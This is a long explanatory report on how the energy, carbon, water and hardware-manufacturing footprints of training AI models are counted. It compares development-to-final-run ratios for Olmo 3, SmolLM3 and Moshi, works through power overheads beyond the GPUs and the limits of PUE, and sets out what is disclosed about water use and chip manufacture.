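The lower one comes from SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports 276,480 GPU-hours for the main run and 161,280 for ablations, debugging and a restart, so the total was 1.6 times the main run. The team ran over 100 ablations in about a month and lost a week to an unexpected fault. The figures exclude post-training, where Olmo 3's development shares were above 91%, so the ratio for the whole project would probably be higher. Even so, 1.6 is well below the 3.2 for Olmo 3's pretraining alone. The SmolLM3 team already had a working recipe from its previous model, SmolLM2, and mostly needed to extend it.

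The higher ratio comes from Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters from the French laboratory Kyutai. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) used the laboratory's logs of 3,534 training runs and totals for the language model Moshi is based on. The project used about 3 million GPU-hours and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and produced 319 tonnes of emissions. The final runs made up less than 4% of the computing, so a footprint for those runs alone would have understated the total more than 25-fold.

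Unlike the Olmo accounts, the Moshi study divides the omitted work by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Designing the model and tuning its settings | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | about 10% |
| Debugging | about 4% |
| Final training | under 4% |

The team discarded 42% of its runs, but most of these 1,472 failures were short, and only four used more than a GPU-year. There were only 80 ablations, but 13 of them used more than a GPU-year. The team did most of the ablation work after training the final model, to test its design choices for the paper and prepare the release. A development figure that counted only work before the final runs would therefore leave out a part of the project that used about three times as much computing as final training.

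Moshi's ratio isn't a good guide to ordinary language models. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that final training took 15.5% of the computing for Moshi's language model, a fairly standard design, so the total was about 6.5 times the final training. For the new speech model built on it, the total was about 40 times the final training. They think novelty explains much of the difference, because researchers can plan a standard language model from years of published results, while Kyutai had to test many ideas for speech at full scale.

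The shares are more reliable than the energy figure. The Moshi team had no power readings, so López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed that the GPUs ran at 95% of their rated power throughout. They warn that this may be too high for debugging and early experiments, but they also had to leave out data preparation and some extra machines that Kyutai rented for three months.

### What company spending suggests

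No large company has published a similar account, but financial documents allow a rough comparison. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that final runs took 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

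For each company, Denain and Wu divided the estimated cost of training its released models by its spending on research computing. The spending figures for the Chinese companies come from the listing documents. To estimate training costs, they took Epoch AI's estimate of the number of calculations used to train each model, converted it into GPU-hours with an assumed efficiency, and then into dollars at $1.50 to $3 an hour. They matched spending with models released about a quarter later, since companies pay for the research before the release.

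The OpenAI estimate depends on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the end of that year. Epoch AI added $3 billion for training to an assumed $2 billion for research. The reports gave only $1 billion for research, as a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years, so it doubled the figure. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a training run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs.

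A single model can also change the result. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost came from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to about 12%. Z.ai's documents report only the computing it bought from others, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

Morrison and colleagues treat these estimates as support for their own result, since their 82.2% for development falls within the 77–90% that the three companies spent on everything except final runs. The two figures cover slightly different work, because the companies' research spending includes synthetic data. When synthetic data is added to the Olmo figures, everything except the final runs accounts for 84% of the electricity, which is still within the companies' range. The agreement makes it less likely that Olmo 3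 is an outlier, but three companies and one non-profit are a small sample, and SmolLM3 falls well outside the range.

Spending on computing is a poor measure of energy use because most of the cost is hardware. Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt data centre that costs about $8.5 billion a year. Under its assumptions about electricity prices, load and cooling, electricity would account for about $590 million of that, or 7%. A company's computing bill therefore mostly reflects how many chips it used, for how long and at what price.

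Experiments' share of spending may not match their share of energy, because a dollar may buy different amounts of electricity in experiments and in final runs. Researchers leave chips idle between experiments, and a rented chip costs the same whether or not it is in use, so spending may overstate the energy experiments use. If a company runs experiments on older, cheaper chips, spending may understate it. For Olmo 3 the difference was small, with development at 82.2% of GPU-hours and 80.9% of GPU energy, but that was one cluster with one main type of chip.

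Financial data show that the figure for a final run can fall while the total rises. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably used more computing to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. The company's research computing was projected to cost about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. If OpenAI had published footprints for only the final runs, GPT-5's would have looked smaller than GPT-4.5's.

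Spending has since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure for all purposes at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It is unknown whether the shares from 2024 and 2025 still hold at that scale.

### Which model should experiments be charged to?

Morrison and colleagues attribute all the experiments to Olmo 3. That is a reasonable choice, but some of the results will also help with later models. SmolLM3 benefited from work on SmolLM2 that isn't included in SmolLM3's total. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that Moshi's final share is so low partly because Kyutai was new and had no earlier work to draw on. They write that the boundary of a project is "more blurry" in laboratories that have already trained language models.

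Some experiments don't clearly belong in any one developer's footprint. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes 26 models that researchers trained to learn how design choices affect a model's ability to handle long documents. Training them took about 170,000 H100 hours and emitted an estimated 42.63 tonnes, not counting initial experiments and evaluation. The researchers released all the models in the hope that reuse will spread the footprint over more work. A developer that applies the findings to its next model could count a share of the 42.63 tonnes but probably won't, and nobody knows how many developers will use the results.

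Accounting standards don't settle which stages of making a model to count. Weidema (2022) concludes in *Comparison of the GHG protocol with the ISO 14040 series* that both sets of rules for product footprints allow different interpretations of which activities belong to a product. An attributional account assigns a product a share of the activities behind it. A consequential account includes only what changes because of demand for the product, so it would leave out an experiment that the laboratory would have run anyway.

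How a developer divides development emissions between models can change a model's total a great deal. If the Olmo team assigned half of Olmo 3's development emissions to future models, its total would fall from 4,251 tonnes to about 2,870, or 4.4 times the emissions of the final runs. To be consistent, the team would also have to assign Olmo 3 part of the development emissions of earlier OLMo models, but that would add at most 159 tonnes. When each generation needs more experiments than the last, assigning emissions to future models lowers the current model's total every time.

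Another option is to divide the energy used to develop a model among the questions it answers. Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model. This method suits a user who wants to know the full footprint of a question. But the developer has to predict how many questions people will ask before it retires the model, and a popular model will appear to use less energy per question than an unpopular one that took the same energy to develop.

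Even without experiments, emissions from a base shared by several models can be counted more than once or left out. Suppose the Allen Institute published a separate model card for each of the four Olmo 3 models, and each card gave the full emissions of that model's final training, including its shared base. The four figures would add up to about 1,254 tonnes, nearly twice the 647 tonnes that the final runs emitted. If each card covered only the model's own post-training, the total would be 39 tonnes.

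A developer can avoid both errors by publishing one total for the model family and stating how it divides that total between models. Experiments can go into the same total or into a separate one for research, as long as they are counted only once. Uncertainty about which model an experiment belongs to doesn't justify leaving it out, since its electricity use and emissions are the same whichever model the developer assigns it to.

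### The minimum request

Morrison and colleagues want developers to report every stage, including post-training, data generation and experiments. They propose that developers who won't do this at least publish a multiplier next to the footprint of the final run, in the form "development cost was N× the final training cost". They argue that their own accounts of a complicated project show that such reporting is practical.

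To publish a multiplier, a developer needs only a record of GPU-hours and a decision about which runs were final, not power readings for each experiment. A multiplier also reveals less than the GPU-hours themselves, so a company that keeps the size of its training runs secret could still publish one. But competitors would learn how much the company experiments relative to what it releases, which some companies may also want to keep secret.

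A developer that publishes a multiplier needs to define it, however. For Olmo 3, development alone used 4.6 times the GPU-hours of the final runs and produced 4.3 times the emissions. Including the final runs raises these ratios to 5.6 and 5.3, and adding synthetic data and hardware raises the emissions ratio to 6.6. A developer could publish any of these five figures as its multiplier. One sentence would be enough to define it, such as "Development used 4.6 times the GPU-hours of the final runs, counting all experiments for this model family and excluding synthetic data."

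## How much electricity use is missed around the chips?

A developer can count every stage of training and still leave out much of the electricity, because many published figures cover only the AI chips. For the final runs of Olmo 3, the chips account for 48% of estimated electricity use. The rest of each server accounts for 25%, the switches and management machines outside the servers for 10%, and cooling and power losses in the building for 17%.

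### What draws power besides the chips

Meta has published an unusually detailed power budget for a large training cluster. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt site with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each rack is budgeted 56 kilowatts, of which its 36 chips, at 960 watts each, account for 34.6. The switches that connect the chips within the rack use 9.4 kilowatts, ordinary processors and memory 3.6, and power-supply losses 2.2. Most of the rest goes to network cards and optical links.

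Outside the racks, the network that connects them adds 11% to their power use. Servers that store and prepare the training data add 10%, and separate cooling racks add 3%. The building's own cooling uses additional power.

Estimates of the power drawn by ordinary processors differ widely. In Meta's budget, processors and their memory draw about a tenth as much as the AI chips, while the BLOOM team estimated that its processors drew a fortieth as much. Lakim and colleagues counted processors at their rated power when they assessed the Arabic model Noor. Each server had four AI chips rated at 400 watts and two processors rated at 280, so the processors should have added 35% to the chips' power. But the 10.7 MWh they report for early experiments matches a calculation with only one processor per server. Counting both would give 12.2 MWh.

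Machines also draw power when they do no useful work. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered a server with eight H100 chips at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, nearly a quarter of what it drew while training a language model.

An idle chip can draw far more power with a program loaded than without one. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, logged 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days. One L40S chip drew about 110 watts while its program waited and 35 watts after the program ended. Training jobs were in this waiting state for 13% of their running time, which accounted for 6% of their energy use. The true energy share may be higher, since the team ignored pauses shorter than five seconds.

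Whether a published figure includes idle and failed machines depends on where the GPU-hours come from. A count based on reservations includes chips waiting for a repair or a restart, but a count based on training logs may not. *Apertus* says its six million GPU-hours also leave out the time spent loading the model's weights.

| What draws power | Chip power × GPU-hours | Software tracker | Rack meter | Whole-building meter |
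|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary processors and memory | No | Usually, with memory estimated | Yes | Yes |
| Server fans, power supplies and switches in the rack | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster network, storage and support servers | No | No | Only with meters on their racks | Yes |
| Building cooling and power losses | Only with a PUE | No | No | Yes |
| Idle and failed machines | If the hours come from reservations | If it runs on them | Yes | Yes |

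A building's meter records all the electricity used there, but a developer that shares the building has to decide how much of the total to attribute to its own training run.

### One training run, six totals

Morrison and colleagues report that Olmo 3's final runs used 1,947 MWh. They calculated this by multiplying the chips' logged energy by 1.74 to account for the other computing equipment, then by a PUE of 1.2, for a combined factor of 2.088. The chips themselves therefore used about 933 MWh, with an average draw of 628 watts per chip.

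The table applies six conventions to the same GPU-hours. Emissions are energy multiplied by 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the value for the Texas power supply.

| Convention | Calculation | Energy | Emissions | Similar published practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged chip power | 1,485,329 h × 0.628 kW | 933 MWh | 310 t | Apertus, which assumed the power |
| Rated chip power | 1,485,329 h × 0.7 kW | 1,040 MWh | 345 t | Meta's Llama 4 card, if its unstated PUE was close to 1 |
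| Logged chip power and PUE | 933 MWh × 1.2 | 1,119 MWh | 372 t | OLMo models in 2025 |
| Rated chip power and PUE | 1,040 MWh × 1.2 | 1,248 MWh | 414 t | IBM, with a PUE of 1.3 |
| Logged chip power, other equipment and PUE | 933 MWh × 1.74 × 1.2 | 1,947 MWh | 647 t | Olmo 3 in 2026 |
| Rated server power and PUE | 1,485,329 h ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW × 1.2 | 2,273 MWh | 754 t | Some outside estimates |

The largest increase comes from the equipment around the chips, which many disclosures leave out. Multiplying the chips' energy by the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) doesn't account for that equipment, or for all of the cooling. The third row adds 187 MWh for the building, but the overhead comes to 325 MWh if the cooling system also has to remove heat from processors, switches and power supplies.

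For this run, a calculation based on rated power overstates the chips' electricity use by 107 MWh, or 11%, but leaves out more than 1,000 MWh used by everything else. The first error offsets only about a tenth of the second, so the rated-power figure is still 47% below the full estimate.

When chips spend much of their time waiting, a calculation from rated power alone can overstate the building's electricity use. With the same multipliers, a chip rated at 700 watts that averages 335 accounts for 700 watts at the building's meter, so the calculation is too high when the average is below 335. The chips drew 620 to 649 watts in Olmo 3's pretraining. In preference optimisation they drew 272 to 361 watts, so overstating the chips' power and omitting the electricity used around them roughly cancel out. The chips that updated the model during reinforcement learning drew 130 to 220 watts, and rated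 power would overstate the building's total for them by half or more. A correction that suits pretraining can therefore be badly wrong for post-training.

Outsiders can make their estimates worse by trying to correct for rated power. *Position* generally assumes that chips draw 60–80% of their rated power, though it uses half in one calculation, and then multiplies by a PUE. For Olmo 3's final runs, the 60–80% range and a PUE of 1.2 would give 749–998 MWh. That estimate would be too low for the chips and would also omit the rest of the server.

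### How reliable is the factor of 1.74?

The factor has two parts, 1.53 for the whole server and 1.14 for equipment outside it. Epoch AI based both on GB200 systems at peak load and warns that real data centres may differ. Morrison and colleagues applied the factor to the older H100 at its average power draw.

Measurements on H100 servers support the first part. Eight chips at 628 watts, multiplied by 1.53, come to 7.7 kilowatts per server. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines the Brookhaven readings with public benchmark data from a cloud company. Training a model of GPT-3's size on 64 servers took an average of 7.67 kilowatts per server, and the Brookhaven server averaged 7.79 kilowatts on a smaller language model. This support is indirect, because the comparison only works if the chips in those servers drew about as much power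 as Olmo 3's did.

Meta's power budget provides a second check, this time for the newer chips. It puts the draw of the 56-kilowatt rack at 1.62 times that of its chips. Meta then cuts the total by about a tenth because the components are unlikely to peak together, which lowers the ratio to 1.42. Epoch AI's ratio of 1.53 is between the two. Meta allows 21% for equipment outside the racks, compared with Epoch AI's 14%, so its overall factor is between 1.7 and 2.0. These are planning figures, but when Meta later ran a test model on the racks, their typical draw fitted the reduced budget, which favours the lower end of that range.

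Epoch AI has also published a higher factor, 1.82, on its *Estimation* page. This is the ratio of the rated power of Nvidia's H100 server, 10.2 kilowatts, to the combined 5.6 kilowatts of its eight chips. Epoch AI describes the factor as covering network switches too, but the calculation seems to include only what is inside the server. Using 1.82 would raise the Olmo 3 total from 1,947 to about 2,037 MWh, so the choice between Epoch AI's two factors matters far less than whether a developer applies any factor at all.

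The factor is least accurate for chips that draw little power, because the power used by fans, memory and network cards doesn't fall in proportion. Eight chips drawing 130 watts each, multiplied by 1.53, give 1.6 kilowatts for the server, which is less than the Brookhaven server drew when idle. The estimate for the chips that updated the model in reinforcement learning must therefore be too low. These chips account for less than 1% of the energy in the final runs, so correcting the estimate would hardly change the total, but a project with more reinforcement learning would need a better method.

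A developer also has to check what its power figure includes before applying the factor. The Apertus team assumed 560 watts for a module that combines an AI chip with an ordinary processor, so multiplying that figure by 1.53 would count the processor twice.

### Measured power in large training runs

Pretraining a large language model keeps chips busy, but they still draw less than their rated power, and whole servers fall further below their ratings. The chips used for Olmo 3 averaged 90% of their rated 700 watts over the final runs. The H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues studied averaged no more than 76% of their rated 10.2 kilowatts on any workload. Even when Latif and colleagues stress-tested the chips and ordinary processors at the same time, the server drew only 8.4 kilowatts.

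Newkirk and colleagues compared both kinds of rated-power estimate with metered energy. Estimates based on the chips' rating were off by 27% on average, and those based on the server's rating by 37%. For the GPT-3-sized run, the chips' combined rating was 27% below the server's measured draw, and the server's rating was 33% above it. In their example of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, their own model gives an estimate of 49 gigawatt-hours, and the server's rating gives 68.

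Some operators keep chips below their rated power. Meta's power supply was fixed, so it had to choose between fewer chips at full power and more chips at reduced power. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering each GB200 from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by 5% but raise the whole cluster's output by 9%, because the same supply could power more chips. They planned for 960 watts and settled on a limit of 1,020 after testing. If Meta applied the method of its Llama model cards to a run on this cluster, using the full 1,200 watts, it would overstate the chips' energy use by at least 18%. The *Apertus 1.5* team also capped its modules, at 660 watts.

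Rated power predicts energy use much less accurately for research clusters, where chips run many short and interrupted jobs. The university cluster used 41.6% of the energy its chips would have used running at full rated power around the clock. That comparison includes hours when nobody had reserved the chips, so the error would be smaller for a developer that counts only reserved hours. It still suggests that estimates based on rated power overstate the chips' energy use more during development than during a long pretraining run.

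These measurements cover only part of the range of training runs. The largest benchmark run in Newkirk and colleagues' study used 512 chips and lasted under an hour, while the largest developers train on tens of thousands of chips for months. Meta's study covers a cluster of that size but doesn't give the total energy of any training run.

### What PUE leaves out

PUE doesn't measure how much useful work the computing does. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, for the same number of passes through the data. The server used 123 kilowatt-hours when it processed 512 images at a time and 30 when it processed 4,096. The first run drew less power but took five times as long. If the building's overhead is proportional to the server's electricity use, both runs have the same PUE.

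Meta runs some calculations only to keep a cluster's power use steady, and discards the results. When thousands of chips pause together to exchange data, power use drops and then jumps back, which can disturb the electricity grid. The dummy calculations fill these pauses and can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. This electricity is counted as computing in PUE, so the extra load leaves the ratio unchanged or improves it.

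The Uptime Institute proposes a different measure, which divides the amount of calculation a server performed by the energy it used. Operators would estimate the amount of calculation from the server's maximum capacity and its average utilisation. Unlike PUE, this measure would show the benefit of newer chips. But dummy calculations also raise utilisation, so the measure could count them as work unless the operator subtracts them.

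Whether electricity counts as computing or overhead depends partly on where it is metered. Newkirk and colleagues point out that the 12 fan modules in an Nvidia server count as computing equipment, although they only cool it. If a server uses 100 units of electricity, including 10 for its fans, and the building adds 20, the total is 120 and the PUE is 1.2. Replacing the fans with a liquid cooling system that adds 5 units to the building's overhead lowers the total to 115 but raises the PUE to 1.28.

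A PUE also has to match the data centre and the period of the training run. Epoch AI cites 2023 US averages of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres and 1.43 for all data centres. Applying them to Olmo 3's final runs gives totals of 1,850 and 2,321 MWh, a difference equal to half the energy used by the chips themselves.

A company-wide average can mislead in the same way because it mixes sites in different climates and buildings of different ages. Even an annual average for the right site may be wrong for a training run of a few weeks. At Meta's cluster, cooling used more power in summer, at times more than Meta had planned for. A developer that trained from June to August and used the annual average would understate its overhead.

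The losses that PUE covers are also easy to count twice. In an example with 20,000 chips, Newkirk and colleagues use a PUE of 1.1, the average that Google's parent company reported, and then add 10% for power conversion and switching. Some of those losses are probably already included in the PUE.

### Software trackers and meters

Developers without access to a meter can run a program that reads the sensors built into the chips. *Position* suggests using CodeCarbon, a widely used program of this kind, to fill in the form that the paper proposes for model cards. CodeCarbon reads GPU power through Nvidia's management software and CPU power through Intel's counters, but it estimates memory power (*Engineering Sustainable Agents*, 2026).

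The sensors are fairly accurate. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite an error of about ±5% for Nvidia's readings and a close match with metered power for Intel's. They found no similar evidence for AMD processors. Most trackers also work only with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, according to *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025).

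Most of the shortfall comes from equipment that has no sensors the software can read. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) plugged a workstation into an energy meter and ran 50 models. CodeCarbon's readings were consistently 20–30% too low. Estimates based on a fixed rated power ranged from 40% too low for large models to 40% too high for small ones. Fischer tested only already-trained models on one machine with a single GPU, so the percentages may not hold for training on a cluster.

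An earlier paper, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), did cover training. It compared four trackers against wattmeters on three kinds of machine.

| Tracker | Share of metered energy |
|---|---|
| CodeCarbon | 80–102% |
| CarbonTracker | 64–85% |
| Eco2AI | 50–68% |
| Experiment Impact Tracker | 13–63% |

The 102% comes from a test in which the wattmeter took only one reading, so it may not be exact. The lowest results are low partly because Eco2AI and Experiment Impact Tracker try to isolate one program's consumption, while a wattmeter records the whole machine. CodeCarbon has a similar mode. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* used it and warns that it leaves out the substantial idle power of a server with eight H100s. Leaving out idle power is reasonable when comparing two programs on the same machine, but a training footprint should include the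 idle power of servers that the run kept occupied.

Even a tracker with perfect sensors would miss much of the electricity a large cluster uses. In Meta's rack, the AI chips, ordinary processors and memory account for 38 of the 56 kilowatts, so a tracker would record about 68% of the rack's electricity and none of what the network and cooling outside it use. Developers can still publish such a reading if they state which components the tracker covered, so that readers can scale it up to account for the rest.

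Rack meters capture most of this missing electricity use, but they need checking too. Ardestani and colleagues found that the meters in Meta's rack power supplies consistently read too high compared with an oscilloscope and with the panels that feed several racks. Meta now uses the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which closely matches the panels' readings.

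## What is published about water, chip manufacture and air pollution?

Even a complete record of a training run's electricity use leaves out the water that evaporates, the emissions from making the chips and the pollution from power plants. Several developers and chip makers have published figures for water or chip manufacture, most of them since 2025. The training disclosures from Meta, Google, Mistral and the Allen Institute include no figures for local air pollution.

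### Water at the data centre and at the power plant

With evaporative cooling, water carries a data centre's heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. In a closed loop, the same water circulates between the servers and outdoor coolers that pass the heat to the air. With either system, the power plants that supply the data centre's electricity also consume water.

Morrison and colleagues estimate that making Olmo 3 consumed 15,887 kilolitres of water, about as much as 140 people in the US use in a year. Development accounts for 10,714 kilolitres, synthetic data for 2,621, the final training runs for 2,512 and hardware manufacture for 40. The Texas cluster's closed cooling loop evaporates no water, so power plants consumed all but the 40 kilolitres for hardware, at 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the team had counted only water used at the data centre, as Google does for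 a Gemini prompt, it would have reported none for training and development.

The figure of zero for on-site water use is less certain for the synthetic data, because the team applied both the water and carbon values from Texas to the Frontier supercomputer. If Frontier's cooling system evaporates water, the project's on-site total is above zero.

Olmo 3's water use would have been much higher at a site with evaporative cooling. Google reports that the median Gemini prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, or about 1.1 litres of on-site water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the electricity used for Olmo 3 would have required another 13,300 kilolitres on site, for a total of about 29,000 kilolitres.

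Cooling without evaporating water often takes more electricity, and Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* reports that companies are increasingly accepting this trade-off. Suppose closed-loop cooling raises a site's electricity use by 10%. At the Texas rate, power plants would consume an extra 0.13 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour the site used before, while the site itself would save 1.1 litres. Total water use would fall, but emissions from electricity would rise by 10%.

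Many more data centres may soon use almost no water on site. NVIDIA has designed its Vera Rubin systems for cooling water at 45°C, which is warm enough to release its heat to the outside air without evaporation. The company says this could greatly reduce or eliminate the water used for cooling. Developers with such systems could truthfully report almost no on-site water use, however much water is consumed by the power plants that supply them.

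Of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, only Meta discloses the water used to generate its electricity. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, calculated from Meta's 2025 disclosures that this was about 24 times the water used at its data centres. Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, told Axios that it was "probably not totally fair" to hold technology companies accountable for this water, but called the question legitimate. Companies already report the carbon emitted in generating their electricity, known as scope 2 emissions, so reporting the water would extend an existing practice.

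Cooling systems and power generation determine how much water each kilowatt-hour requires, so Morrison and colleagues argue that policy should focus on them instead of AI workloads. But total water use also depends on how many kilowatt-hours the workload consumes. Olmo 3's development consumed more than four times as much water as its final runs, with the same cooling and power supply.

### Withdrawal and consumption

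A power plant with once-through cooling withdraws a very large amount of river water but consumes little, because it returns nearly all of it, warmer. A plant with cooling towers withdraws much less but evaporates a larger share of it. Withdrawal matters for fish and for plants that depend on the river's flow, while consumption reduces the water left for everyone downstream.

The choice between reporting water withdrawn and water consumed can affect a water footprint more than any other choice. At the American average rates that Li and colleagues give, generating Olmo 3's electricity would withdraw about 538,000 kilolitres of water and consume about 38,000. At the Texas rate, it would consume about 15,850. A developer could describe any of these three figures as "water use".

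The online tracker waterlens repeats an estimate from environmental groups that xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis draws about 1.3 million gallons (4,900 kilolitres) of water a day from an aquifer. At that rate, the site would draw as much water in just over three days as Olmo 3 consumed in total. But the Memphis figure measures water withdrawn, not consumed, and xAI has not disclosed how much of it evaporates or how much of the site's computing is used for training.

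Mistral's figure of 281,000 cubic metres of water for Large 2 is almost 18 times the Olmo 3 total, but it includes water consumed in answering users' prompts. Mistral's later split of the emissions suggests the model gave nearly 900 million answers. At 45 millilitres each, those would have consumed about 39,000 cubic metres, leaving roughly 240,000 for training and hardware. Without an energy figure, readers can't tell whether Mistral used far more electricity than the Olmo team or more water per kilowatt-hour.

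### What chip makers disclose about manufacturing

Morrison and colleagues write that GPU manufacturers do not disclose the impact of making their products. This is out of date for carbon, because NVIDIA has published footprints for two products, one of which contains the chip that trained Olmo 3. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per baseboard, or 164 per GPU. A baseboard holds eight H100s and the switches connecting them. Memory accounts for 42% of the total, the GPUs and other integrated circuits for 25%, and cooling parts for 18%. For the newer B200, NVIDIA gives 2,274 kilograms per baseboard, or 284 per GPU.

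The consultancy WSP calculated both footprints, and a third party reviewed them. The footprints include data from suppliers of the most important parts, but stop at the factory gate and leave out the rest of the server. They also cover only greenhouse gases, so they can't replace the Olmo team's rough estimate of the water used in manufacturing. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) adds that NVIDIA discloses too little about its assumptions and calculations for outsiders to reproduce the H100 result.

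Falk and colleagues made their own estimate for the older A100 of 141 kilograms per card, including delivery by air and disposal. They took a card apart, removed the packaging of some components with hot sulphuric acid to measure the silicon inside, and analysed which metals the parts contained. The BLOOM team had assumed 150 kilograms without access to any such data.

Google's *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) puts the embodied emissions of TPUs, the chips the company designs for itself, at 386 to 1,101 kilograms per chip. An update by Huang and Patterson, *AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026), explains that Google's method also covers the host server and a share of data-centre construction, which probably accounts for much of the difference from NVIDIA's figures. Google's method leaves out racks and network equipment.

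A training run's share of these emissions depends on how long the developer assumes the chip will last. If manufacturing an H100 emits 164 kilograms, that works out to 6.2 grams per hour over three years of constant use, or 3.1 grams over six. Keeping chips busy also lowers the emissions per hour of use, but Falk and colleagues warn that running them hard for long periods can wear them out sooner.

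| Source | Chip | Embodied emissions per chip | Lifetime | Per chip-hour | Equipment covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | H100 | 164 kg | 4 years | 4.7 g | Share of GPU baseboard |
| NVIDIA | B200 | 284 kg | 4 years | 8.1 g | Share of GPU baseboard |
| Falk and colleagues | A100 | 141 kg | 3 years | 5.4 g | GPU card, delivery and disposal |
| *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* | TPUs | 386–1,101 kg | 6 years | 7–21 g | Chip and host server |
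| Morrison and colleagues | H100 | About 455 kg | 4 years | 13 g | Probably the whole server |

The hourly figures assume constant use. NVIDIA's figure for the baseboard gives 39 tonnes of embodied emissions for the 8.34 million H100 hours behind Olmo 3, compared with 108 tonnes at the rate the team used. The rest of the server could well account for the 69-tonne difference, which is under 2% of the project's total in any case.

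Chip makers also publish embodied emissions per calculation, which are much harder to compare. NVIDIA reports a fall from 0.66 grams per exaflop (a billion billion calculations) for the H100 baseboard to 0.50 for the B200. Total embodied emissions per baseboard rose by 73%, but emissions per calculation fell because the B200 is more than twice as fast. Huang and Patterson's figures for Google's newest TPU, Ironwood, imply about 17 grams per exaflop, 34 times NVIDIA's value for the B200.

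That gap comes mostly from how the companies count calculations, and very little of it from how they make their chips. NVIDIA's values match dividing emissions by the calculations a baseboard would perform if it ran nonstop for four years at its maximum speed, which it reaches only by skipping calculations that involve zeros. Google divides by the calculations its chips actually performed. A developer that applied NVIDIA's 0.50 grams to the calculations in a real training run would greatly understate its embodied emissions.

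Total emissions can rise even when the footprint per calculation shrinks. Greenpeace's *NVIDIA's FY2026 sustainability report reveals Scope 3 emissions have nearly tripled* quotes a rise in the company's scope 3 emissions from 3.6 million tonnes in fiscal 2024 to 10.7 million in fiscal 2026, and attributes it mainly to suppliers' manufacturing. Part of the change may come from better data, because NVIDIA replaced spending-based estimates with supplier data for key components.

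### How clean electricity raises the share of manufacturing

Manufacturing makes up more of the footprint on a cleaner grid, as it did for Lucie, where it reached 46%. Falk and colleagues compared BLOOM, trained in France, with GPT-4, which they assumed OpenAI trained on A100s in Iowa. Electricity accounted for 86.9% of the climate impact in France and 96.8% in Iowa. The share for manufacture, delivery and disposal was therefore about 13% on the low-carbon grid and 3% on the high-carbon one. (The study's abstract gives 96% for electricity in BLOOM's case, which conflicts with its detailed results.)

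The Olmo 3 project gives a wider range. The table keeps the project's electricity use and 172 tonnes of embodied emissions fixed and changes only the grid.

| Grid | Carbon intensity | Emissions from electricity | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower, as estimated for Finland's LUMI | 4 g/kWh | 49 t | 78% |
| France, as in the BLOOM study | 57 g/kWh | 700 t | 20% |
| Texas, as reported | 332 g/kWh | 4,079 t | 4% |
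| Coal-heavy | 600 g/kWh | 7,372 t | 2% |

Manufacturing is a small part of the footprint in Texas but would be most of it on the hydropower grid, so a developer that moves to a clean grid has more reason to include hardware manufacturing in its total.

Contracts for clean power also raise the embodied share of emissions, even if the physical supply doesn't change. In Google's TPU study, embodied emissions are about 9–12% of the total with location-based accounting and 20–26% with market-based accounting. They reach about 60% in a scenario with 90% clean power. For Ironwood, Huang and Patterson give 8% with location-based accounting and 23% with market-based accounting.

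When a developer reports zero market-based emissions, the only emissions left to count are those from manufacturing. Meta reports zero for Llama 4, which used 7.38 million GPU-hours. Using NVIDIA's emissions figure and assuming a four-year life, the GPU baseboards alone would add about 35 tonnes of embodied emissions. Readers can't make the same calculation for Gemini or Gemma because Google doesn't publish their chip-hours, although it has published more than Meta about how its chips are made.

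### Metals and toxic substances

Carbon emissions are a poor measure of the other environmental effects of making chips. Falk and colleagues estimated 16 kinds of environmental impact and found that manufacturing caused 85% of the mineral depletion from training BLOOM and 71% for GPT-4. It also caused more than 94% of the cancer-related toxicity for each model. Buying clean electricity for the whole training run would not reduce these impacts from manufacturing.

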